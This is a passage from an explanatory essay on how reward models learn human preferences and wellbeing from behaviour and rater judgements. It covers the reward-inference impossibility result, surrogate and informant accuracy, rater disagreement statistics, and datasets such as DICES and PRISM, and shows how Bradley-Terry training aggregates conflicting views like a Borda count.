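- The policy, π, is what the person does in every possible situation, so p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the policy. Even the complete policy is compatible with any reward function, because for every reward function there is some planner that turns it into that policy.

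The most striking case is a reversal. For any planner p, define an opposite planner, −p, that does with a reward function R whatever p would do with −R. Two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

So a rational Daniel who wants to finish the mountain race enters it, trains in the rain and crosses the line. An anti-rational Daniel, who wants to avoid finishing but gets every decision wrong, does exactly the same.

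The second Daniel is a ridiculous hypothesis, but we can't rule it out by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a couple of minus signs, so the ridiculous hypothesis is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one, such as that Daniel wants nothing and just behaves as he does, or that his only goal at each moment is to do exactly what he is about to do. A realistic account takes a much longer program because it has to specify his biases and how strong each one is.

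The reversal has been proved, given a reasonable choice of programming language, but the claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture supported mostly by qualitative arguments. One of the paper's arguments is that irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and any full account of human bias would have to include such details.

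The problem also applies to comparisons by raters. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that raters tend to choose the option with the higher score. If you assume instead that they tend to choose the one with the lower score, and reverse the sign of every score, the predictions and the loss are the same, so the comparisons are no evidence for the usual assumption over the reverse. Developers make the usual assumption because it is obviously more sensible, and a system that maximised the reversed scores would seek out whatever raters found worst.

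Most real mistakes are less extreme. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman consider people who have false beliefs or who give too much weight to immediate rewards. If somebody keeps buying doughnuts on the way to work, a model that treats mistakes as random will infer that they want doughnuts, while one that allows for temptation can infer that they would rather not buy them. But researchers have to decide which kinds of mistake to allow for, and Armstrong and Mindermann say this sort of assumption can't be inferred from behaviour.

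### Can shared assumptions fill the gap?

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. In a follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong suggests that AI systems could use the same assumptions.

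Armstrong's example is a poker game in which Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and expect to lose to him. We could seemingly find out by watching how she responds to his flirting or listening to what she tells her friends, but Armstrong argues that this works only because we already assume that she is a normal human. An Alice who loves Bob could act in every situation just as a money-lover would. We ignore this possibility because no human we know of is like that. People also agree far more often than chance that someone is angry, or that being drunk impairs judgement. He calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" because developers could extract people's existing assumptions without deriving them from first principles.

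Critics in the comments raise two main objections. One is that extracting these assumptions is no easier than the original problem. To find out how Ruth interprets Daniel, an AI system would have to interpret Ruth, whose behaviour is just as ambiguous as his. Armstrong agrees, but thinks both problems can be solved if we also look inside the brain. Two people who act identically may still differ in which outcomes they represent to themselves as better or worse. Evidence from the brain would therefore get around the theorem, which covers only behaviour. He admits that the neuroscience needed is mostly science fiction for now, and a critic points out that we would still need assumptions about which brain processes count as someone's preferences.

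The other objection is that shared interpretations can be wrong. One critic rejects any AI design that treats a person as having certain values merely because other people currently think so, because those people may be badly informed or confused. Armstrong answers that the way humans model each other is part of what defines human values. The critic instead treats people's interpretations as evidence, which more information and reflection might overturn.

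I think the evidence on agreement supports Armstrong less than his examples suggest, because anger and drunkenness are easy cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently. They also cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In harder cases, it may matter a lot whose assumptions a developer extracts.

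Even if people agreed perfectly, their interpretations could be wrong. The natural way to check is to ask the people concerned, but this also requires an assumption, because reports are behaviour too. An anti-rational Daniel who hated his run would tell everyone that he had loved it. Few people would object to assuming that most reports are sincere and roughly right, and we can then measure how accurately other people judge someone's feelings and wellbeing.

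### Friends and relatives as judges of wellbeing

Studies usually ask people to rate their own wellbeing and ask a friend or relative to rate it too. Across 44 samples with 8,897 people in total, the average correlation between the two ratings is 0.42. If both sets of ratings follow a normal distribution, friends or relatives would put two randomly chosen people in the same order as the self-ratings about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

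Agreement is higher for happiness and satisfaction with life than for pleasant feelings, and lowest for unpleasant feelings, which is a problem for using informants to detect suffering. Agreement is also higher for older people, for questionnaires with several questions, and when several informants rate the same person. The last two effects suggest that part of the disagreement is noise, which averaging reduces.

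*Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* compared people's ratings of their own loneliness with their partners' ratings of them. The average correlation was 0.51 in one study and 0.39 in another. For one widely used scale, correcting for the unreliability of the questionnaires raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.68. Partners therefore seem to know a good deal about each other's loneliness, but they miss some of it, since even the corrected correlations are below 1.

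A correlation can also hide a consistent bias. If Ruth rated everyone exactly two points lower than they rated themselves, her ratings would still correlate perfectly with theirs. *Child and Adult Factors Related to Quality of Life* compares autistic adults' ratings of their own lives with informants' ratings. The adults' average for social life was 69.5, while the informants' was 56.1. The informants' averages were also about nine points lower for physical and psychological wellbeing. Yet the two groups' averages were almost identical on a single question about overall quality of life.

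Only about 22 of the adults rated themselves, while informants rated up to 49, so the averages come from partly different groups. Those who rated themselves had better cognitive and social skills, which might explain the gap if their lives were also better. But informants gave similar ratings to adults who could rate themselves and those who couldn't, so the difference in groups probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

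All these informants knew the person well, so crowdworkers who judge strangers probably do worse.

### Predicting what a patient would want

Hospitals rely on this kind of judgement when a patient is too ill to make decisions. A surrogate, usually a relative, is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test surrogates, researchers ask patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, then ask their surrogates to predict the answers.

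*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a similar median of 71%, but agreement ranged from 33% to 100%.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how patients' answers were distributed. If 70% of patients would refuse a ventilator in a certain situation, a stranger could be right 70% of the time by always predicting refusal. Surrogates who were right 68% of the time in that situation would do slightly worse, even if they knew the patients well.

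The 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate when they had talked to the patient about such decisions, or when the patient had picked them. The dementia review includes two smaller studies with more encouraging results. In a 1994 study by Sulmasy, with 50 pairs, prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. But not going to church was associated with a 34% increase, so I am cautious about both numbers. In a 1997 study by Matheis-Kraft, with 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a member of the research team. A prompted conversation about values may be more useful than the conversations families usually have, though one small study is weak evidence.

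Ordinary conversations seem to make surrogates more confident. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, the main effect of such discussions appears to be that surrogates are less likely to say they don't know. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* also found that surrogates draw confidence from past conversations with their partner. This is a reason not to treat a rater's confidence, or how well they know the subject, as proof of accuracy.

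Professionals aren't reliably more accurate. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes substantial differences between what patients want and what clinicians believe they want. It also cites a study in which the care orders in patients' medical records matched their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. Poor record-keeping may explain some of that mismatch, so the figure is an imperfect measure of how well doctors understand their patients.

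### Projection

People probably misjudge others partly because they use their own wishes as a guide. In the study of surrogates among older adults, the surrogates believed that they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Some of their errors may also have come from different attitudes to risk. A husband who knows that his wife wants to recover might choose a dangerous operation for her because he would accept the danger for a small chance of recovery, even if she would not.

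Projection can still help people judge others. Most people, by definition, hold the majority view on any yes-or-no question, so their own preference is a reasonable first guess at a stranger's. *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* reports simulations in which learners who relied partly on their own preferences did slightly better than learners who started out neutral.

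Suppose 70% of patients would refuse a treatment and 30% would accept it. Each patient has a surrogate. Surrogates' wishes for themselves split the same way, but each surrogate's wishes are unrelated to the patient's. The table compares two ways of predicting what a patient wants.

| Method | Correct for patients who would refuse | Correct for patients who would accept | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
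| Assume the patient wants what you want | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Assume the patient wants what most people want | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Projection (assuming others share one's own view) is more accurate than chance overall, but much less accurate for people in the minority. Always predicting the majority view is more accurate overall than projection, but it is wrong about everyone in the minority. A dataset of judgements about "a typical person" has the same weakness if someone uses it to make decisions about an individual.

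Feedback ought to correct projection. In the simulations, the influence of a learner's own preferences on their initial beliefs faded as evidence came in, but a direct bias in their choices persisted despite a lot of evidence against it. The workers who ranked the ETHICS scenarios received no feedback from a subject, so nothing in the task would have corrected them if they projected.

A patient preference predictor is a proposed algorithm that would estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for a patient, and 21 supported the idea. They wanted to decide for themselves how to use its predictions, and some worried that it would be biased against minority groups or that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The table shows how bias against minority groups could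 arise even with accurate data. An algorithm with little information about a patient beyond what most people want will be wrong about patients whose wishes are unusual.

The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, whatever the patient would have chosen. Even a predictor that was always right wouldn't have helped them decide.

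### What a person's own report can settle

So far, we have treated the person's own answer as correct, which for wellbeing is a convenient assumption. *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) defines wellbeing as the match between a person's actual and ideal lives, and notes that there is no gold standard for measuring it. Researchers therefore check whether people's own ratings and informants' ratings converge.

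Suppose both ratings partly reflect the person's true wellbeing and their errors are unrelated. The correlation between them is then the product of two numbers, which are each rating's correlation with the truth:

0.42 = (accuracy of own rating) × (accuracy of informant's rating)

The correlation of 0.42 between people's own ratings and informants' ratings isn't enough to work out how much of the disagreement comes from the informants' errors. If both are equally accurate, each has a correlation of 0.65 with the truth. If people's own ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, the informants' ratings have a correlation of only about 0.53. A second informant would give three correlations and three unknowns, which is enough to solve for each rater's accuracy. But if someone's cheerful manner misleads both informants, their shared error would increase their agreement and make the person's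 own rating look less accurate than it is.

Some psychologists suspect that when people rate their own lives as a whole, they partly report their mood at that moment. But these ratings are more stable from month to month than scores based on how people felt during a particular day, which would be surprising if mood were the main influence.

How much authority a person's report has depends on the question. If Daniel says he enjoyed his run, that is about the best evidence there is of how it felt. His prediction on Friday that he would enjoy it has less authority, because he could be wrong. The surrogate studies rely on similar predictions, since patients say what they would want in a situation they have not yet experienced. People's views can change after living with an illness, so a surrogate who disagrees with the patient's current answer might still be right about what the patient will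 later want.

We also can't tell from his report of enjoyment whether the run was good for him. Even a hedonist, who would judge the afternoon by that report, would have to count how the run affected the rest of his year.

Some people, such as unconscious patients, can't report on their own wellbeing or correct a relative's mistake about it. Every accuracy figure here comes from people who could answer for themselves. Applying those figures to people who can't means assuming that others judge them about as accurately. For someone who has never been able to communicate, there may be no way to check that assumption.

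## Why do raters disagree, and when is disagreement information?

When developers can't check a judgement against the subject's own report, they usually compare it with other raters' judgements. They add the answer to the training data if most raters agree, and often discard it otherwise. Discarding it makes sense if the disagreement comes from mistakes. But people also disagree because they enjoy different things or hold different values, and that disagreement is accurate information about the people whose views the model is meant to learn.

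### Sources of a split vote

Suppose ten raters compare a Friday evening at a party with twelve friends to one at home alone with a book. Six choose the party and four the book. The table lists possible reasons for the split and what a researcher would probably find by asking again or asking differently.

| Source | What happened | What further questions would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | A rater meant to choose the party and clicked on the book | The rater gives the other answer next time |
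| Ambiguous item | Some raters imagined a person who wanted a quiet night, and others a person nobody had invited out | Raters converge once the text says which it is |
| Different tastes | Raters judged by what they would enjoy themselves | Each rater repeats the same answer, but they converge when the question is about a friend whose tastes they all know |
| Different values | Raters agree on how each evening would feel, but some think friendship matters more than comfort | Each rater repeats the same answer, extra detail doesn't help, and the raters give different reasons |
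| Mood or fatigue | At the end of a long shift, any party sounds exhausting | Answers change with the time of day or the length of the session |
| Answer made up on the spot | A rater has no view but has to click on something | Answers change at random, or with the wording and the order of the options |

Asking the same question twice can show whether a difference lasts, but not whether it comes from tastes, values or a different reading of the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the word "helpful". If one rater always takes it to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will be consistent. A researcher has to ask them what they understood, or compare their answers across many items, to discover that they are answering different questions.

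### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who answer at random will still agree fairly often, so researchers usually correct for chance. The best-known correction is the kappa statistic, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree. p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

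Suppose Ruth and Sam judge 100 pairs of evenings. Each picks the first evening half the time, and they agree on 80 pairs. By chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of them, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

Now suppose the two raters read 100 messages and flag any whose author seems to be in distress. Each flags ten, but they never flag the same one. They still agree on the 80 messages that neither flagged. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 = −0.11. Raw agreement is 80% in both cases, but in the second there is no evidence that the raters are looking for the same thing.

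Like a Bradley-Terry gap, kappa can't distinguish raters who firmly disagree from raters who are all unsure.

Whether low agreement is a problem depends on the aim. If raters are judging whether a patient is in pain, or whether a message breaks a written rule, two who disagree can't both be right, so low agreement means they need clearer instructions, more evidence or more training. If the aim is to learn what people think makes a good evening, the six-to-four split is the result, and a developer who removes it discards the minority's views. The ETHICS workers were judging pleasantness, but they had the first kind of task because they were all estimating the view of a typical American. Some of their disagreement must therefore have been error.

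### What an agreement filter removes

Take V2V's rule that at least eight of nine workers must agree. If a share p of the population prefers one video in a pair, and the nine workers are a random sample, the probability that the pair survives is:

P(survives) = p⁹ + 9p⁸(1 − p) + (1 − p)⁹ + 9(1 − p)⁸p

The first two terms cover the cases where the majority's choice gets nine or eight votes, and the other two cover those where the minority's choice gets that many.

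| How the population splits | Chance that the pair survives |
| --- | --- |
| 95 to 5 | 93% |
| 90 to 10 | 77% |
| 80 to 20 | 44% |
| 70 to 30 | 20% |
| 60 to 40 | 7% |
| 50 to 50 | 4% |

Suppose a developer starts with equal numbers of 90–10 and 60–40 video pairs. After filtering, the 60–40 pairs make up only 9% of the data. They are also unrepresentative, because each one passed the filter only because its sample of workers was unusually lopsided. In about one in twenty of them, the recorded winner is the video most people like less.

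A model trained only on pairs that passed the agreement filter has very little evidence about close calls. In the Bradley-Terry model, the right gap between two scores is 2.2 when raters split 90–10 and 0.4 when they split 60–40. Since V2V doesn't record dissent, training widens both gaps. The model may well be as confident about a new pair that would divide people as it is about an easy one. Test accuracy won't reveal the problem, because the test pairs passed the same filter.

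The filter also hides minority preferences in the pairs it keeps. A 90–10 split could mean that everyone prefers the party and a tenth of the answers are mistakes, in which case recording only the winner improves the data. It could also mean that a tenth of people find crowded rooms unbearable. Their votes would then disappear from most of the pairs that concern them, and the model would learn that parties are better for everyone.

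Less demanding filters keep more of the contested pairs. If at least four of seven checkers must confirm a ranking that matches the majority view, a pair that splits raters 60–40 is kept 71% of the time. A strict filter is still reasonable for testing whether a model gets uncontroversial cases right, but it is a poor way to build a model that will be used on contested ones.

### Many ratings of the same conversations

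Nine raters are too few to show how a population divides, let alone how groups within it differ. To show both, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the US rate the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. A second set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of raters in the US and India. The people talking to the chatbot had tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe, so the ratings are about safety, though several questions concern harm to people.

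The researchers dropped 19 of the 123 raters for poor work. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". In-house safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Careless clicking alone is unlikely to produce such a lopsided pattern. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they were probably applying a stricter standard. These disagreements count as the crowd's errors if the target is the company's policy, and as the experts' errors if it is public opinion.

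Aroyo and colleagues also compared agreement within racial and ethnic groups. Latine raters agreed with each other the most on a chance-corrected measure, while White raters had the largest share choosing the group's most popular answer. A group that mostly gives one answer will score well on the second measure even if its members rarely flag the same conversations, so anyone claiming that one group is more united than another needs to say which statistic they used.

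It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement in DICES is sincere. Raters answered 16 safety questions about each of the 350 conversations, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to 1% of the questions would flag about 15% of safe conversations. The quality check also removed people who gave every conversation the same label, which could have excluded someone who sincerely found them all safe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from error needs more work. Having raters judge some of the conversations twice would have helped.

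### Preferences across countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about controversial matters. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers converted to a score out of 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

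Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities are in a chatbot. They mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a chatbot should reflect their values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26.

The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also changed with the topic, and they varied a lot between random samples of 100 participants, so some of the regional differences are probably noise. But people who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, differed in which answers they liked.

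Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small panel picks one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Compared with representative panels of 100 people, panels of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the US sample slightly better overall but suited non-white Americans less well.

No model was most people's favourite. The most popular one in the US sample came first 45% of the times it appeared, usually against three others. Choosing at random among four models would put each first 25% of the time, so the result also shows considerable agreement.

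A slider lets people show how strongly they prefer an answer, which a forced choice between two options can't do. However, two people with equally strong preferences may give scores of 70 and 90, and Kirk and colleagues expect the extra effort of placing a slider to add some noise.

### Do people agree with themselves?

If Ruth and Sam disagree, it helps to know how often each of them would answer the same question differently if asked again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each question, two patients needed a kidney and only one could have it. The larger of two experiments recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Six of the 60 questions in each session were repeats, shown twice per session with the patients and their details in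 a new order.

When one patient had a clearly stronger claim, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. On the three controversial questions, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. In one of these, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain twenty years, but had no dependants and had waited three. Overall, people chose the first patient 53% of the time.

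The published figures for this question make it possible to estimate how much of the disagreement lasts. Let p_i be the probability that person i chooses the first patient on any one occasion. Then:

disagreement between two people = disagreement of one person with themselves + 2 × Var(p_i)

With a 53–47 split, two random people give different answers about 50% of the time. The average stability of 86.4% and its spread imply that two answers from the same person differ about 20% of the time. The remaining 30 percentage points, or three-fifths of the disagreement, come from lasting differences between people. If each person had answered only once, it would be impossible to separate these lasting differences from people's inconsistency in their own answers.

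Boerstler and colleagues make a more pessimistic comparison using the full set of questions. They fitted statistical models to people's choices and found that models of the same person predicted the same choice for 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of different people. The method probably understates this surprisingly small gap, because each same-person model was fitted to a single session, while the models of different people were fitted to all their sessions and so were less noisy. Even for an artificial chooser with perfectly consistent rules, the method produced only 89% self-agreement.

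Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the kidney question above. A confirmation window let them correct slips, but they did so in fewer than 2% of cases. Answers were less stable when a person's other choices implied that the two patients had similar claims, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Some people may have been indifferent, in which case they could choose differently each day without changing their minds, though Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would not be indifferent.

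In a larger study with a similar design, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. Only a third of those who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, and the ones who stayed may have been more careful than most.

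Many participants relied on fewer details about the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from changes that reflect what people care about, but Keswani and colleagues note that choices alone don't reveal the cause. The changes also make people harder to predict. Models fitted to individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

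### Are the answers preferences at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many answers in RLHF datasets don't express a preference. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who asked people the same political questions at different times and found that their earlier and later answers were only weakly related on several issues. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this from a constructed preference, which someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference contains some information about a person's values, but it can change with the wording of the question.

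They argue that developers should check whether answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. To support this, they looked for inconsistencies in existing datasets. PRISM contains 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, 17% of the ratings of requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

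These inconsistencies are real, but their meaning is less clear. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where identical exchanges received conflicting scores, and judged 57% of them to be non-attitudes. That percentage doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general, because they selected the cases for being inconsistent. It also depends on the researchers' view of which content people could have an opinion about. A simpler explanation for some cases may be that PRISM showed several answers side by side, so the same greeting could look good next to three poor replies but dull next to three better ones.

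When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict reversed on 18.6% of the requests. The less consistent half of raters had rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. But a rater who gives almost everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters may partly favor severe raters over careful ones. The paper leaves open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

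They also answer several objections:

- **Better statistics could absorb the noise.** A model could estimate how reliable each rater is. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a random answer should be dropped, while an answer that depends on the wording calls for a better question, and a single measure of noise would treat them alike.
- **The raters weren't paying attention.** The reply is that inconsistencies remain among raters who passed attention checks, and that they vary with the content.
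- **Checking costs too much.** Repeating a small share of the items would already help.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, which fits the 99% stability on the easy kidney questions. The concern is greatest for contested questions about values, which include many questions about how well someone's life is going.

### Moods that raters share

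A bad mood does little harm to a large dataset if other raters are in a good one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens when many raters are in the same state, for example because they all work long shifts on distressing material. They write the probability that raters prefer answer y to answer y′ as an average over states s:

P(y over y′) = average over s of σ(r(y, s) − r(y′, s))

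Here r(y, s) is how good answer y seems to a rater in state s.

Suppose rested raters are evenly split between a comforting answer and a blunt one, while 70% of exhausted raters prefer the comforting one. If exhausted raters supply 60% of the labels, the comforting answer wins 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 70% = 62% of the time, and a reward model learns to score it 0.5 higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions only makes the estimate of 62% more precise. Filtering for agreement doesn't help either, since raters in the same state agree with each other more.

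The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has shown that the effect is large enough to matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present it as a hypothesis and propose a way to test it. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot answers. Datasets also rarely record how long a rater had been working or what they had just read. A company with its own raters could test the idea fairly cheaply by repeating the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift.

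### Several acceptable answers

Forced choices can make raters appear to disagree when they don't. If two raters would be happy with either of two answers but each has to pick one, they will pick different ones about half the time.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, avoided this by letting people accept as many answers as they liked. Twenty Malaysians judged chatbot answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics, with three answers and three raters per prompt. One example is the date of independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority. Keeping only the most popular answer would discard other acceptable answers to those prompts.

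Chua and colleagues take the discarded answers as evidence of valid alternative points of view. Their raters' written reasons support this in some cases, but the finding that 79% of prompts had two or more answers with majority support adds little. The raters accepted 65% of all answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure mostly reflects how readily the raters accepted answers, and three raters per prompt are too few for it to show much more.

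A reward model also doesn't have to ignore the less popular answer. If raters split evenly between two answers, it gives them equal scores. But forced choices don't record whether everyone would accept both answers or whether each is unacceptable to half the raters. A wellbeing score based on these choices could therefore rate two evenings that everyone would find pleasant the same as two that would each make half of people miserable.

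### How the question changes the answer

People's answers can also depend on the question even when the values involved are fixed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, participants compared short routes that a vehicle took through a simple game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. It might collect more points so far on one route but make better decisions about where to go next on the other, so the better route depended on whether participants judged the points or the decisions.

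The researchers tried to shift people towards one standard or the other. They showed some participants the relevant calculation, trained others to apply a standard, and only reworded the question for a third group. Each method had a significant effect for at least one standard. The calculation and the training worked well, while the rewording worked only in some settings. Training people on one game and testing them on another failed for one of the standards, perhaps because the participants were tired.

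Judging the game is very different from judging someone's life, but a question about Daniel's Saturday can be just as ambiguous. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people who knew their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

They aim to make people's answers fit the assumptions of the algorithm that learns from them. This is useful when the developer has good reason to choose a particular standard. But a developer could also raise kappa by training every rater to count only pleasure. The raters would then agree more about which evening is better, but this wouldn't be evidence that only pleasure matters.

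## What does a model learn when its raters disagree?

If a developer trains an ordinary reward model on every rater's answers, training has to merge their conflicting views, because the model gives each option only one score. This happens even if nobody has decided how to merge them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' answers but that the model never sees, such as who the rater is or how they read the instructions. The paper proves that, with hidden context, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others across all voters.

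### The Borda count

Suppose raters compare three Friday evenings: a party (A), dinner with one friend (B) and an evening alone (C). Of these raters, 60% rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Under the usual Borda rule, an option gets two points from each voter who puts it first, one from each who puts it second and none from the rest. The average scores are:

- Party: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
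- Dinner: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- Evening alone: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

Dinner wins, although 60% of raters prefer the party to dinner. Adding up each option's vote shares against the other options gives the same numbers. For example, the party gets 60% against dinner and 60% against the evening alone, for a total of 1.2.

The Bradley-Terry model gives the same order because of how the loss works. With a single pair of options, the loss is lowest when the predicted share of votes equals the actual share. With three pairs and only one score per option, the model may not be able to match every share, but at the lowest loss it still matches each option's total:

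sum over b of σ(U(a) − U(b)) = sum over b of (share of raters who prefer a to b)

An option with a higher score has a higher predicted share against any opponent, so it has a higher predicted total. Since the predicted and actual totals are equal, ordering the options by score ranks them by total votes.

In this example, the best fit puts dinner 0.3 above the party and the party 1.2 above the evening alone:

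| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party over dinner | 60% | 42% |
| Party over evening alone | 60% | 78% |
| Dinner over evening alone | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are 18 percentage points off, and more data would not improve them.

Dinner may still be the better plan for a group, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank the party last. But the developer didn't choose this rule, and its result depends on which other options are in the data. If the option of an evening alone were removed, the party would beat dinner 60–40. In RLHF, the other options are whatever answers the language model happened to write.

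Raters can also manipulate a Borda count. If the 60% pretended to prefer an evening alone to dinner, dinner's score would fall to 0.8, the evening alone would rise to 1.0 and the party would win with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF gives raters the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that raters compare every pair equally often, and that the model can give each option any score. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, so the Borda count only approximately describes what a reward model learns in practice.

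### How much people care

A vote also doesn't measure how much each voter stands to gain or lose. Suppose that, compared with the alternative, an option makes 60 people better off by 1 unit of wellbeing and 40 people worse off by 5. It wins the vote 60–40, but total wellbeing falls by 140 (60 × 1 − 40 × 5 = −140). If the 60 people gained 5 units and the 40 lost 1, the vote would be the same, but total wellbeing would rise by 260. An algorithm given only the votes can't tell these cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any algorithm that learns only from comparisons will, for some population, rank options differently from their average utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

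Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. If the chatbot were trained with a reward model based on customers' comparisons, it would mention the grant less. Most students would have slightly less to read, but some poorer students might never learn how they could afford college.

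Another of their results explains why strong feelings count for so little. An option's Borda count is its average percentile across people, and its percentile for each person is the share of all options that the person likes less. For a low-income student, information about the grant might go from the 90th percentile to the 99th if it became ten times more valuable, but it can't go above the 100th however valuable it becomes.

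One alternative is to ask people for ratings and fit them by ordinary regression, which recovers average utility. This works only if a given rating means the same thing from everyone, which was already a problem with the PRISM sliders. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Can inconsistency reveal intensity?

People probably contradict themselves more often when they don't much mind which option they get, so in principle their inconsistency could show how strongly they feel.

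Suppose each of the 100 people answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own utilities. Someone who would gain 1 unit from the option picks it 73% of the time, and someone who would lose 5 picks it 0.7% of the time. The option gets 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 0.7% = 44% of the votes, so it now loses, which is the right result if total wellbeing is the standard.

But this depends on how careless the raters are. If they all took more care and their random errors shrank to a third of their size, the 60 would pick the option 95% of the time and the 40 would almost never pick it. The option would get 57% of the votes and win, although nobody's wellbeing had changed.

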